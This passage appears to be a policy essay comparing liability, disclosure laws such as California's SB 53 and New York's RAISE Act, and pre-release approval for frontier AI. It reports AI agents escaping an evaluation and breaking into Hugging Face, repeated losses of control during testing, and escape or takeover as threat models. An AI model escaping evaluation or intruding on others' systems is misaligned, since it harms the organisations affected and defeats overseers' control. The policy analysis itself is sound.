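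In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) argues that the choice between lawsuits and advance regulation should depend on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

AI developers know more about their models than legislators do, which favours liability, but they may still know too little. A company that wrongly believes its model cannot help anyone build a weapon will see no reason to pay for safeguards against that, however strict the liability. Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York City Council that AI companies were unusually prone to this sort of mistake. A carmaker that underestimates a danger soon learns of it from injuries and lawsuits, but an AI company that underestimates the chance of a catastrophe might not find out until one happens.

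Victims might also have nobody to sue. The model bill would relieve them of proving carelessness, but they would still have to prove that a particular developer's model caused the harm. Courts normally ask whether the defendant more probably than not caused it. If a poisoner used one of three rival models and left no record of which, and each was equally likely, each developer would have a one-in-three chance of being responsible, and all three could escape liability. Courts have occasionally divided the damages according to probability in such cases, but the bill does not require this. Its joint liability would not apply to these three developers either, because it covers companies that worked on the same model or its predecessors.

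### A $50 billion firm and a $500 billion disaster

The most serious difficulty is that a company cannot pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) calls a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full the damages it owes. Suppose an AI company worth $50 billion has a model with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm, and a safeguard costing $1 billion a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm a year but reduce the company's expected losses from liability by at most $250 million, so liability alone would not give the company enough financial reason to adopt it.

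| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of disaster | 1% | 0.5% |
| Yearly cost of the safeguard | $0 | $1 billion |
| Average yearly harm to everyone | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Total cost to society | $5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Average yearly damages the firm pays | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total cost to the firm | $0.5 billion | $1.25 billion |

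The safeguard would leave society $1.5 billion a year better off but the firm $750 million a year worse off, so the firm has no financial reason to buy it. In general, a safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of disaster by *d* is worth *d* × *h* to society, where *h* is the harm. To a firm with assets *y*, it is worth only *d* × *y* when *y* is smaller than *h*. Here the firm could pay only a tenth of the damages, so it has a tenth of the incentive it should have.

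Some AI developers are worth much more than $50 billion, which narrows the gap. But much of their market value depends on future sales of their models, which investors would probably expect to fall after a model caused a disaster. Companies can also move risky work into subsidiaries with few assets. In 1990, as soon as it was clear that a new law would effectively remove the dollar limits on liability for oil spills, shippers and oil cargo owners began reorganizing their businesses to reduce their exposure. The model bill addresses some of this by covering parent companies that manage an AI model's development from day to day, but it does not cover passive investors.

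Negligence can work slightly better than strict liability for a firm in this position. If a court would treat the safeguard as reasonable care, a firm that installed it would owe nothing after a disaster. Installing it would then save the firm the full $500 million in average yearly damages, rather than the $250 million it would save under strict liability, so a safeguard that cost $400 million would be worth buying only under negligence. The firm would still refuse one that cost $1 billion. The advantage disappears if the firm doubts that a court could tell which safeguards were reasonable, as it may well do under technical uncertainty.

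This firm could pay in full for harms between $1 billion and $50 billion, so strict liability would give it the right incentive as long as it understood the risk and expected victims to win their lawsuits. Many plausible AI disasters, such as a cyberattack on a hospital network, may fall in that range. The model bill addresses these more convincingly than the disasters that most worry its supporters.

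### Compulsory insurance and the Price-Anderson Act

A legislature could make the company insure against the whole $500 billion. If the insurer charged the average loss, the premium would be $5 billion a year without the safeguard and $2.5 billion with it. The company would then install the safeguard, because spending $1 billion would save it $2.5 billion. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company's work, and might employ specialists that a state government could not afford.

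But the insurer would have to know that the safeguard halves the risk. If it could not tell safe developers from reckless ones, it would charge both the same premium, and a fully insured company would have even less reason to be careful than an uninsured one. Insurers have no accident record to calculate the odds from, although Carpenter and colleagues propose that they price detailed invented scenarios instead. Cover of $500 billion for one company is also far more than insurers normally provide. The Future of Life Institute describes AI catastrophes as too large for any insurer to absorb, and its model bill does not require insurance.

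A yearly tax equal to the average harm would avoid the need to find $500 billion at once. The company in the example could afford $5 billion a year, at least for a while. However, the government would have to estimate the probability of disaster to set the tax, and liability was appealing because it didn't require the government to make that estimate.

Congress faced a version of this problem with nuclear power. In the 1950s private insurers would insure a reactor for about $60 million. A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Companies were reluctant to build reactors at their own risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy the available insurance, provided up to $500 million more from the government, and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, which was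 8 per cent of the property damage estimated for the worst case.

Since Congress amended it in 1975, the Act has relied on a pool that every reactor owner must pay into if an accident at any plant in the country exhausts that plant's own insurance. The insurance and the pool now total roughly $16 billion. After a major release of radiation, operators must also give up many of their usual defences, which brings the system close to strict liability.

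Pooling gives each owner a reason to care how well the others run their plants, but the cap weakens the incentive to be careful because owners pay nothing for damage above it. Congress accepted the cap to get reactors built and relied on federal regulators, rather than liability, to make them safe. The regulators licensed each reactor and set its safety requirements, at a cost that people still argue about.

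A pool would be harder to set up for frontier AI because there are few developers. If five firms worth $50 billion each contributed everything they had, they would cover half of a $500 billion loss and all go bankrupt. Legislators might then have to choose between a low cap, which would leave most victims uncompensated, and a promise of public money, which would make taxpayers the insurer.

### Harm that no court can repair

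Even unlimited money would not solve the problem in the worst cases. Paying a victim's family does not undo the death. If a disaster killed a large part of a country's population, its courts might not be working at all, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, the outcome that Jacob Coxon warned the New York council about.

The threat of damages also stops growing once it reaches everything a company owns. A firm worth $50 billion would lose the same amount in a $50 billion disaster as in one that killed everybody. The prospect of their own deaths ought to make its executives more careful than any lawsuit would, but they have that incentive without liability law, and Coxon expects a loss of control despite it.

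Supporters of liability can fairly reply that the same precautions may prevent both large and small disasters. Suppose the $1 billion safeguard also halved a 5 per cent yearly chance of a $40 billion accident. This would save the firm another $1 billion a year on average, on top of the $250 million from the larger disaster, so the firm would now buy the safeguard. Liability for the smaller accident would thus reduce the risk of the larger one. The argument works if, for example, better security prevents both ordinary crime and a model's escape, but it fails if the worst disasters need precautions of their own. Nobody yet knows how often they do.

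*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that neither liability nor regulation controls risk properly by itself. Regulators know too little about the risk, and injurers may avoid a lawsuit or be unable to pay, so it is generally better to use both. Shavell's earlier comparison concludes that the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. A frontier model that could help someone cause an epidemic would seem to pose such a hazard, but a government would need to know much more about such models than it does now to regulate them well.

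## The case for disclosure and government expertise first

If governments know too little about frontier models to regulate them well, they could begin with laws whose main purpose is to find out more. Laws of this kind in California, New York and Illinois make frontier developers publish safety policies and report serious incidents, but mostly let the developers decide which precautions to take. Supporters of this approach also want governments to hire experts and learn to test models, so that they are ready if stricter rules prove necessary.

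### What information is worth

Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a new technology will cause $100 billion of harm, and that a restriction costing $20 billion would prevent it. A legislature that never restricts the technology expects to lose $10 billion, and one that restricts it at once loses $20 billion for certain. If the legislature could find out whether the technology was dangerous, and restrict it only if it was, the expected loss would be $2 billion. The legislature should therefore be willing to pay up to $8 billion to find out.

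Real tests sometimes fail to detect a danger, and the probability of danger may be higher than one in ten. The table gives the expected loss in each case, excluding the cost of the test and assuming no false alarms.

| | Danger has a 1 in 10 chance | Danger has a 1 in 2 chance |
|---|---|---|
| Never restrict | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Restrict at once | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Restrict only if a perfect test finds the danger | $2 billion | $10 billion |
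| Restrict only if a test that misses half of dangers finds it | $6 billion | $30 billion |

Relying on even the poor test is better than both alternatives when the danger is unlikely, but worse than restricting the technology at once when the danger is as likely as not. So the case for gathering information first is strongest for someone who thinks a catastrophe is possible but improbable, or who expects tests to be good.

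The information is also worthless if it arrives after the harm, or if nobody has the power to act on it.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock call their version of this approach radical optionality. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend freely on building the capacity to regulate later. They assume that transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, may arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to handle it. They also assume that its military importance means it will eventually need some government oversight, and that building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so a government that waits for the technology to arrive will be too late.

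They do not defend the first assumption, but they don't need it to be very probable. Bullock (2026), in a shorter statement of the argument, thinks even a small chance that it is true is enough. New York's experience supports the last assumption. The state's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), little more than three months before the law it administers was due to take effect.

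Winter and Bullock think that people who would leave AI to the market tacitly assume it will never become very powerful, though they have some sympathy for these people and accept that overregulating nuclear energy did great harm. Hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes as important militarily as nuclear weapons, governments will step in whatever libertarians prefer, and an unprepared government would probably do it clumsily. AI companies therefore have reasons to want competent regulators. The comparison with weapons is a little unfair, since AI has many more peaceful uses, but it only has to show that some regulation is coming.

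Winter and Bullock also reject the strictest form of the precautionary principle, which would ban a technology until its developer proved it harmless. Such a rule would block transformative AI for the foreseeable future and take no account of the harm the ban itself might do. Some scholars reply that human extinction would be an infinite loss, which outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that advanced AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so its benefits could be infinite too. They add that authoritarian countries would probably continue the research.

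They fall back on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. This rule is weaker than it looks, because if a past technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it.

Their last argument is that even someone who wants much stricter laws should support these measures, because the stricter ones have no realistic chance of passing soon. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events up to June 2026, likewise found that the toughest bills in the US states failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Members of Congress have proposed much stricter bills since that summer's break-ins by AI agents, but none has become law.

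The "radical" part is the spending. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital". They argue that even if a measure had a 95 per cent chance of being useless, the other 5 per cent would justify its cost a thousand times over. For a $1 billion programme, success would have to be worth $20 trillion for that to be true. Breaking even would require only $20 billion, which is much easier to believe. The argument supports large budgets, but a finance minister would still have to choose between programmes.

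### What governments would do with the money

Winter and Bullock distinguish between transparency requirements, which make companies publish information, and reporting requirements, which make them send it to a government agency. Publication lets academics and campaigners check a company's work at no cost to the taxpayer, but it can reveal trade secrets. Confidential reports can contain much more detail if the agency can keep them secure. Winter and Bullock doubt that most state governments can, so they would leave detailed reporting to the federal government.

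The United States nearly had such a system. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety test results, and how they protected their model weights, to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The companies suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. Some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, and the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

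Once companies are publishing and reporting, Winter and Bullock would add audits, in which outsiders check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

They also want to protect whistleblowers, because a danger can be serious without being illegal. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities by April 2026, and they think releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal. California already protects employees who report lawbreaking. Its 2025 AI law, SB 53, extends this protection to warnings about catastrophic risk, but only for employees whose job is "assessing, managing, or addressing" such risks. A programmer who noticed a problem by chance might not qualify. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments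 had narrowed the protection. A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect employees who warn an agency about a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security.

To strengthen testing, some advocates of this approach want Congress to give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation a permanent legal basis and more money. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, receives about ten times its funding. They would also fund independent organisations that evaluate models. Staff may be harder to find than money, since AI companies can pay many times a government salary. They suggest faster hiring and a reserve corps of private-sector experts the government could call on in an emergency.

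Some of their proposals would make later laws easier to adjust, for example by letting an agency update the definition of a frontier model. Others are rules that take effect only if a specified event occurs, such as a model showing a particular dangerous ability. These rules are important because most of the other measures provide information but no way to use it to stop anything. But choosing the event in advance would be difficult, because legislators would have to know what the danger will look like.

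Bullock takes seriously the worry that a government given new powers will look for reasons to use them. The essay's answer is that Congress and the White House should supervise the agencies, and that testing models or hiring experts gives officials little power to abuse. Winter and Bullock deliberately left broader emergency powers off the list because they thought the US government was already misusing such powers to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. That is a good reason for caution, but a government following their advice could discover an urgent danger and then have to ask a legislature for permission to deal with it.

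### Whether the burden is negligible

Winter and Bullock say these measures "would impose only negligible burdens on AI companies". This seems right for the abandoned federal rule. They estimate that about five companies would each have sent one email every few months, mostly about tests and security measures they already had.

SB 53 is more demanding. ZwillGen, a law firm, warned developers that they might need to overhaul their policies, combine them into a single framework and comply with it rigorously, because misleading statements could now lead to civil liability. But the heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. If such a company hired twenty people at $500,000 each to work only on compliance, it would spend $10 million a year, which is at most 2 per cent of its revenue and far less for the largest companies.

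Other costs are harder to quantify. Winter and Bullock concede that audits are "not quite as light-touch" as reporting, that onerous reports could slow innovation, and that very broad whistleblower protection might help employees take trade secrets. They reply that careful drafting can prevent this. But a legislature that doesn't understand the technology may not draft the rules well enough to keep them light.

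Disclosure also has a downside for the public, because a company that can be sued for breaking a published promise has a reason to promise less. Publishing and reporting look like a small burden for the biggest developers, but nobody has yet shown that the same is true of compulsory audits.

### How California came to a disclosure law

California's legislature first tried a stricter approach, passing State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill covered models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or comparable harm. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have required yearly independent audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. Fisher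 Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes the bill as imposing strict liability, but a duty of reasonable care is closer to ordinary negligence.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) begins with eight of California's representatives in Congress taking the unusual step of intervening to oppose a state bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California needed safety protocols and enforceable penalties, but objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted any solution to be "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

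Newsom then sought advice from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill. Its motto was "trust but verify", meaning that the state should rely on the industry's expertise but have independent ways to check what companies say.

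Bommasani and colleagues found that AI companies kept much information private, including where they got their training data, how they tested models before release, and what happened afterwards. They recommended public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, and legal safe harbours for outside researchers who test models. They also proposed a system for reporting adverse events, since even perfectly designed safety policies would not prevent every accident. These reports could show whether existing agencies could handle a problem or needed new powers. They advised the state to keep revising the thresholds that determine which companies a law covers, and to replace the measurements behind them if necessary.

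Senator Scott Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow these recommendations. In July 2025 his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the bill as building on the working group's approach. Newsom signed it that autumn, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The most significant duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

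These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines by a number of casualties or an amount of damage. If they change the framework materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. They must also publish the results of their risk assessments and privately send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

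Newsom complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but he signed SB 53, to which the same complaint applies. This suggests that he cared more about how much a bill required of companies. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no prescribed tests, and no ban on releasing a dangerous model.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York made a similar change within a single bill. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, would have required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban on release and resembles SB 53. All frontier developers must publish reports about their models and notify the state of critical safety incidents, and large ones must also publish a safety framework.

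| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, final version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Safety policy | Write one, follow it and take reasonable care | Publish one and follow it | Publish one |
| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes | No | No |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | 72 hours |

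New York has done more than California to create an office that can use the information. Large developers must register with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, which opened its online portal on 10 November 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the law a week later. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the larger fine is 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue.

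Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) stresses that incident reports in New York are exempt from the state's public records law. Confidentiality should make companies more candid, and it keeps details of a vulnerability away from attackers. But if the office ignored an alarming report, hardly anyone outside would find out. Confidential reporting therefore depends on the quality of the staff who read the reports, and New York is still hiring those staff.

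### A federal bargain and Britain's choice

Companies dislike following different rules in different states. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has drafted a federal statute that would require disclosure nationwide and bar states from making their own rules for three years. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte's original FRONTIER Act combined national disclosure with limits on state rules in much the same way.

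Winter and Bullock think uniform federal requirements would be better than a patchwork of state laws. They would accept a single bill that replaces state disclosure rules with federal ones, but they oppose overriding state laws before Congress has decided what should replace them. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill. If the moratorium had passed, states could have waited a long time for a federal substitute, since Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023.

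Ball's bargain is much better than that moratorium, because the public would get a disclosure law at once and the bar would expire. But the scope of the bar still matters a great deal. In 2026 Illinois went beyond SB 53 by requiring annual audits of frontier developers, which a federal bar covering frontier safety would have prevented. Three years is also a long time in AI, given that the entire history of SB 53, from Wiener's amendments to the first year's lessons, has taken about a year and a half.

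Britain has expertise in its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and recruits researchers from the leading companies, but it has no disclosure law or other frontier AI statute. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain would pursue the compact while it chairs the G20 in 2027.

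*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Burnham indicated these international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September. Most frontier developers are American, so a British law would have limited reach, and waiting for a common standard could spare companies another set of rules. But the government will have to rely on voluntary cooperation until then, and international agreements are rarely quick. Passing a short disclosure law first would not obviously have weakened Burnham's position at the G20.

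### The first year of SB 53

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. Legislators would want to know about such an event, but according to Pho, California officials said it did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Wiener said that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake.

New York might have missed it too. Bot Mutiny lists a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury among the incidents that developers must report there. An agent that breaks into a company's computers without hurting anyone may not count. The drafters set a high threshold to spare companies from filing trivial reports, but near misses often provide the most useful information about a disaster that has not happened yet.

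California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, learned more by using older powers. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also alleges that the company ignored its own policies and answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted documents. OpenAI says it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations, and that every major AI lab has the same problem.

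No court has ruled on these allegations. Still, people who favour leaving AI to general law can point out that Bonta did not need an AI statute to investigate or sue. Supporters of disclosure laws can answer that a state should not have to go to court to find out how often a company has lost control of its software.

Much of this activity took place before any release. Companies increasingly use their most capable models internally, including to do AI research, and outsiders have little oversight of this, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes. The paper recommends telling regulators what these models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge. The private summaries that SB 53 requires could include all of this if the state insisted on it.

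A different weakness of the public frameworks is that developers can revise them without telling readers what changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and followed 710 individual commitments from one version to the next. Zhu counted a change as material if, for example, a company dropped a test or raised the level of danger at which it would act, and then checked whether the company's own account of the revision would have alerted a reader to the change.

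Companies did not disclose 64 per cent of material changes, counting cases where they mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. If those cases count as disclosed, the share falls to 30 per cent. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were more likely to leave out a weakening (70 per cent) than a strengthening (52 per cent).

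The exact percentages should be treated with some caution, because an AI system did the first round of coding and Zhu was the only human who checked it. However, repeated runs mostly agreed with one another, and Zhu's corrections made the companies look slightly better. The study also includes revisions from before SB 53 took effect, so it does not show that the law caused companies to retreat. It does show that the law's duty to justify changes is poorly aimed, because a company can explain in general terms why it revised a framework without listing what it revised. Zhu would require the list, which would take a company almost no effort to produce. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of the revisions to one of its policies.

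Companies publish frameworks, as they did before the law, but it is hard to tell how good the disclosures are. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, lists basic matters that California is still working out, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. Until the state decides how much detail it expects, a vague framework may satisfy the law as well as a precise one.

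The Carnegie study calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and values it chiefly as a source of evidence for later laws. It says California should strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make progress much faster. Several contributors have ties to the subject, including Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group behind the law and now works at Anthropic, and Ball, who was an adviser and now works at OpenAI. One would expect people with these ties to favor SB 53, so the gaps they list carry more weight than their praise.

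### Disclosure without verification

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) thinks SB 53 would be "woefully inadequate" as a national law. A company must keep the promises in its framework, but ARI points out that nobody routinely checks whether it does, so the attorney general has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and suspicion. According to ARI, a company could also comply by announcing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant, and it could abandon an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version of its framework.

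ARI's most serious point is that, even when disclosure succeeds, SB 53 would not require a company to do anything to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovered in a model it had already released. The law also gives officials no emergency powers. In the terms of the earlier example, California would have a test result it could not use. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that the law provides "disclosure of intent" where catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance.

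Defenders of SB 53 mostly reply that it was never meant to be the last law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A company that published a promise to do nothing would also give strong evidence to anyone who later sued it for negligence, and its customers and insurers could read the promise too. But this deterrent, like liability itself, works best for harms that the company could pay for.

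A better reply is that states have begun to add the missing checks. Illinois now requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and publish the results. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* also describes two new California laws. One has a state agency work with outside groups on standards for independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The other creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor's office calls these the first such standards in the country. Virginia's legislature has ordered a study of how to license similar bodies.

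These laws came about a year after SB 53, which is fast for legislation, and they are the next step Winter and Bullock recommended. They address ARI's complaint about verification better than its complaint about standards. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but if Daniel Kokotajlo's account of OpenAI's evaluations is right, this would not have exposed the danger there before the Hugging Face break-in.

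Auditors also have to be independent of the companies they inspect. The Transparency Coalition compares them to the accountants who check company finances, and acknowledges the case of Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came out. Fear of a similar collapse may keep AI auditors honest, but they don't yet have the generations of experience and agreed standards that accountants had. Even a competent auditor who found a serious danger could only report it, and someone else would need the authority to block the model's release.

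## The case for requiring approval before release

An approval law would give a government agency the power to block a dangerous model. It would also shift the burden of proof to the company, which could not release a model until it had persuaded the agency that the model was safe enough. Under the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, a company can release a model unless officials find some other legal ground to stop it.

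Supporters of requiring approval argue that if a technology could cause an irreversible disaster, the first conclusive evidence of danger may be the disaster itself. Most other products can go on sale before anyone has settled whether they are safe, because the maker can recall a bad one and compensate the people it hurt. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff points to social media, where Congress left private companies to regulate themselves and, in Schiff's view, failed. The coalition whose letter ARI published in September asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, even for internal use.

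The United States already requires approval before a new medicine can be sold. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it without testing its safety, and more than 100 people died. Congress then required manufacturers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the agency, received an application for a sedative called thalidomide. She had no proof that the drug was harmful, but she thought the safety data were poor and kept asking for more. Doctors abroad soon found that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States, where it had never gone on general sale.

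### Weak and strong precaution

Versions of the precautionary principle differ greatly in what they would require. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments declared that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version is weak because it removes one excuse for inaction but leaves governments free to weigh costs. Few people would dispute it, since people already act on uncertain dangers when they buy smoke alarms.

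In 1998, a meeting of environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, adopted a strong version of the precautionary principle, under which the people proposing an activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proving it safe. In 2002, the legal scholar Richard Stewart sorted the principle's many formulations into four types, each of which has a rough counterpart in AI policy.

| Stewart's version | What it means for a risky activity | A comparable rule for AI |
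|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | Uncertainty does not rule out regulation | Almost any AI safety law |
| Margin of safety | Stay well below the level at which anyone has seen or predicted harm | A limit on how fast capabilities grow |
| Best available technology | Use the best safeguards unless the developer shows there is no appreciable risk | Binding safety standards |
| Prohibitory | Forbid the activity unless the developer shows there is no appreciable risk | Approval before release |

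Bernie Sanders's bill on superintelligence would go further than any of these. It would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Showing that a system was safe would not exempt its developer from a permanent ban.

An approval law can be much milder than one that amounts to a ban, depending on what the developer has to show. The FDA, for example, approves chemotherapy drugs even though they carry appreciable risks.

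### Sunstein on catastrophic harm

Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the strong precautionary principle, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that it is paralysing because nearly every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. If regulators hold back a new drug, patients may die without it, and if they ban nuclear power, utilities may burn more coal. People overlook these risks because they focus on the one in front of them.

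Sunstein nevertheless defended a narrower principle for catastrophes, most fully in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). At a minimum, regulators should take account of the expected loss from a catastrophe, even an improbable one that people would otherwise neglect. A more cautious regulator would also pay extra for a margin of safety. A homeowner who expects to lose an average of £200 a year from fire will usually pay more than that for insurance, and a government can reasonably do the same. Very large disasters also do damage beyond the deaths they cause, since they can destroy the hospitals and trade that survivors depend on.

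When regulators cannot assign probabilities at all, Sunstein thought it could sometimes make sense to choose the option with the least bad worst case. But he thought they should still consider what the precaution costs, whether it creates dangers of its own, and whether a cheaper one would do. A legislator who follows Sunstein therefore needs more than the possibility of catastrophe to justify an approval law.

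### When to choose the least bad worst case

Philosophers call the rule of choosing the least bad worst case maximin. In its simplest form, the decision about a new model looks like this:

| | The model is safe | The model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release it now | Benefits start now | Catastrophe |
| Hold it until someone shows it is safe | Benefits start later, or never | No catastrophe |

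Maximin favours holding the model, because the worst result of waiting is a loss of benefits. But it is a ridiculous rule for everyday life. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker with a tedious job who is offered a much better one in Chicago but would have to fly there. Because the plane might crash, a New Yorker who followed maximin would keep the tedious job.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner tried to specify when the rule is reasonable. He took three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls: the decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes that they could hardly accept. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic, so that nobody can invoke a disaster merely by imagining it. The flight to Chicago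 fails the first two conditions, since airlines' accident records provide reliable probabilities and the New Yorker badly wants the job.

Frontier AI easily meets the condition about probabilities, since estimates such as Alex Turner's one in three are opinions. Extinction would also plainly be unacceptable, as would an epidemic that somebody started with a model's help. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because someone with an untreatable disease cares a great deal about what a more capable model might discover and would not regard the present as a satisfactory minimum.

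An approval law fits Gardiner's conditions better if it delays the gains without losing them. Waiting three months for a model that may help cure a disease is bad for the patients who die in those months, but most of the benefit remains. Gardiner's argument is therefore more persuasive for holding back a particular model while people examine it than for an indefinite ban.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

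The economist Martin Weitzman reached a gloomier result about whether ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle catastrophes. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) asks how much people today should give up to be sure of having one more unit of consumption in the future. The answer is an average over every future that might occur:

E[β × C^(−η)] = ∞

Here C is future consumption as a share of today's, β is a discount for waiting, and η measures how much more a dollar matters to people when they are poor. E is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. Under certain assumptions this average is infinite, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem.

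For example, if η is 2, each halving of consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that consumption falls by half, the expected value of an extra dollar depends on how quickly the probabilities shrink for worse disasters.

| Consumption left | Value of an extra dollar | Slowly shrinking chance | Chance × value | Quickly shrinking chance | Chance × value |
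|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 1 in 100 | 0.04 | 1 in 100 | 0.04 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 1 in 200 | 0.08 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.016 |
| 1/8 | 64 | 1 in 400 | 0.16 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0064 |
| 1/16 | 256 | 1 in 800 | 0.32 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0026 |

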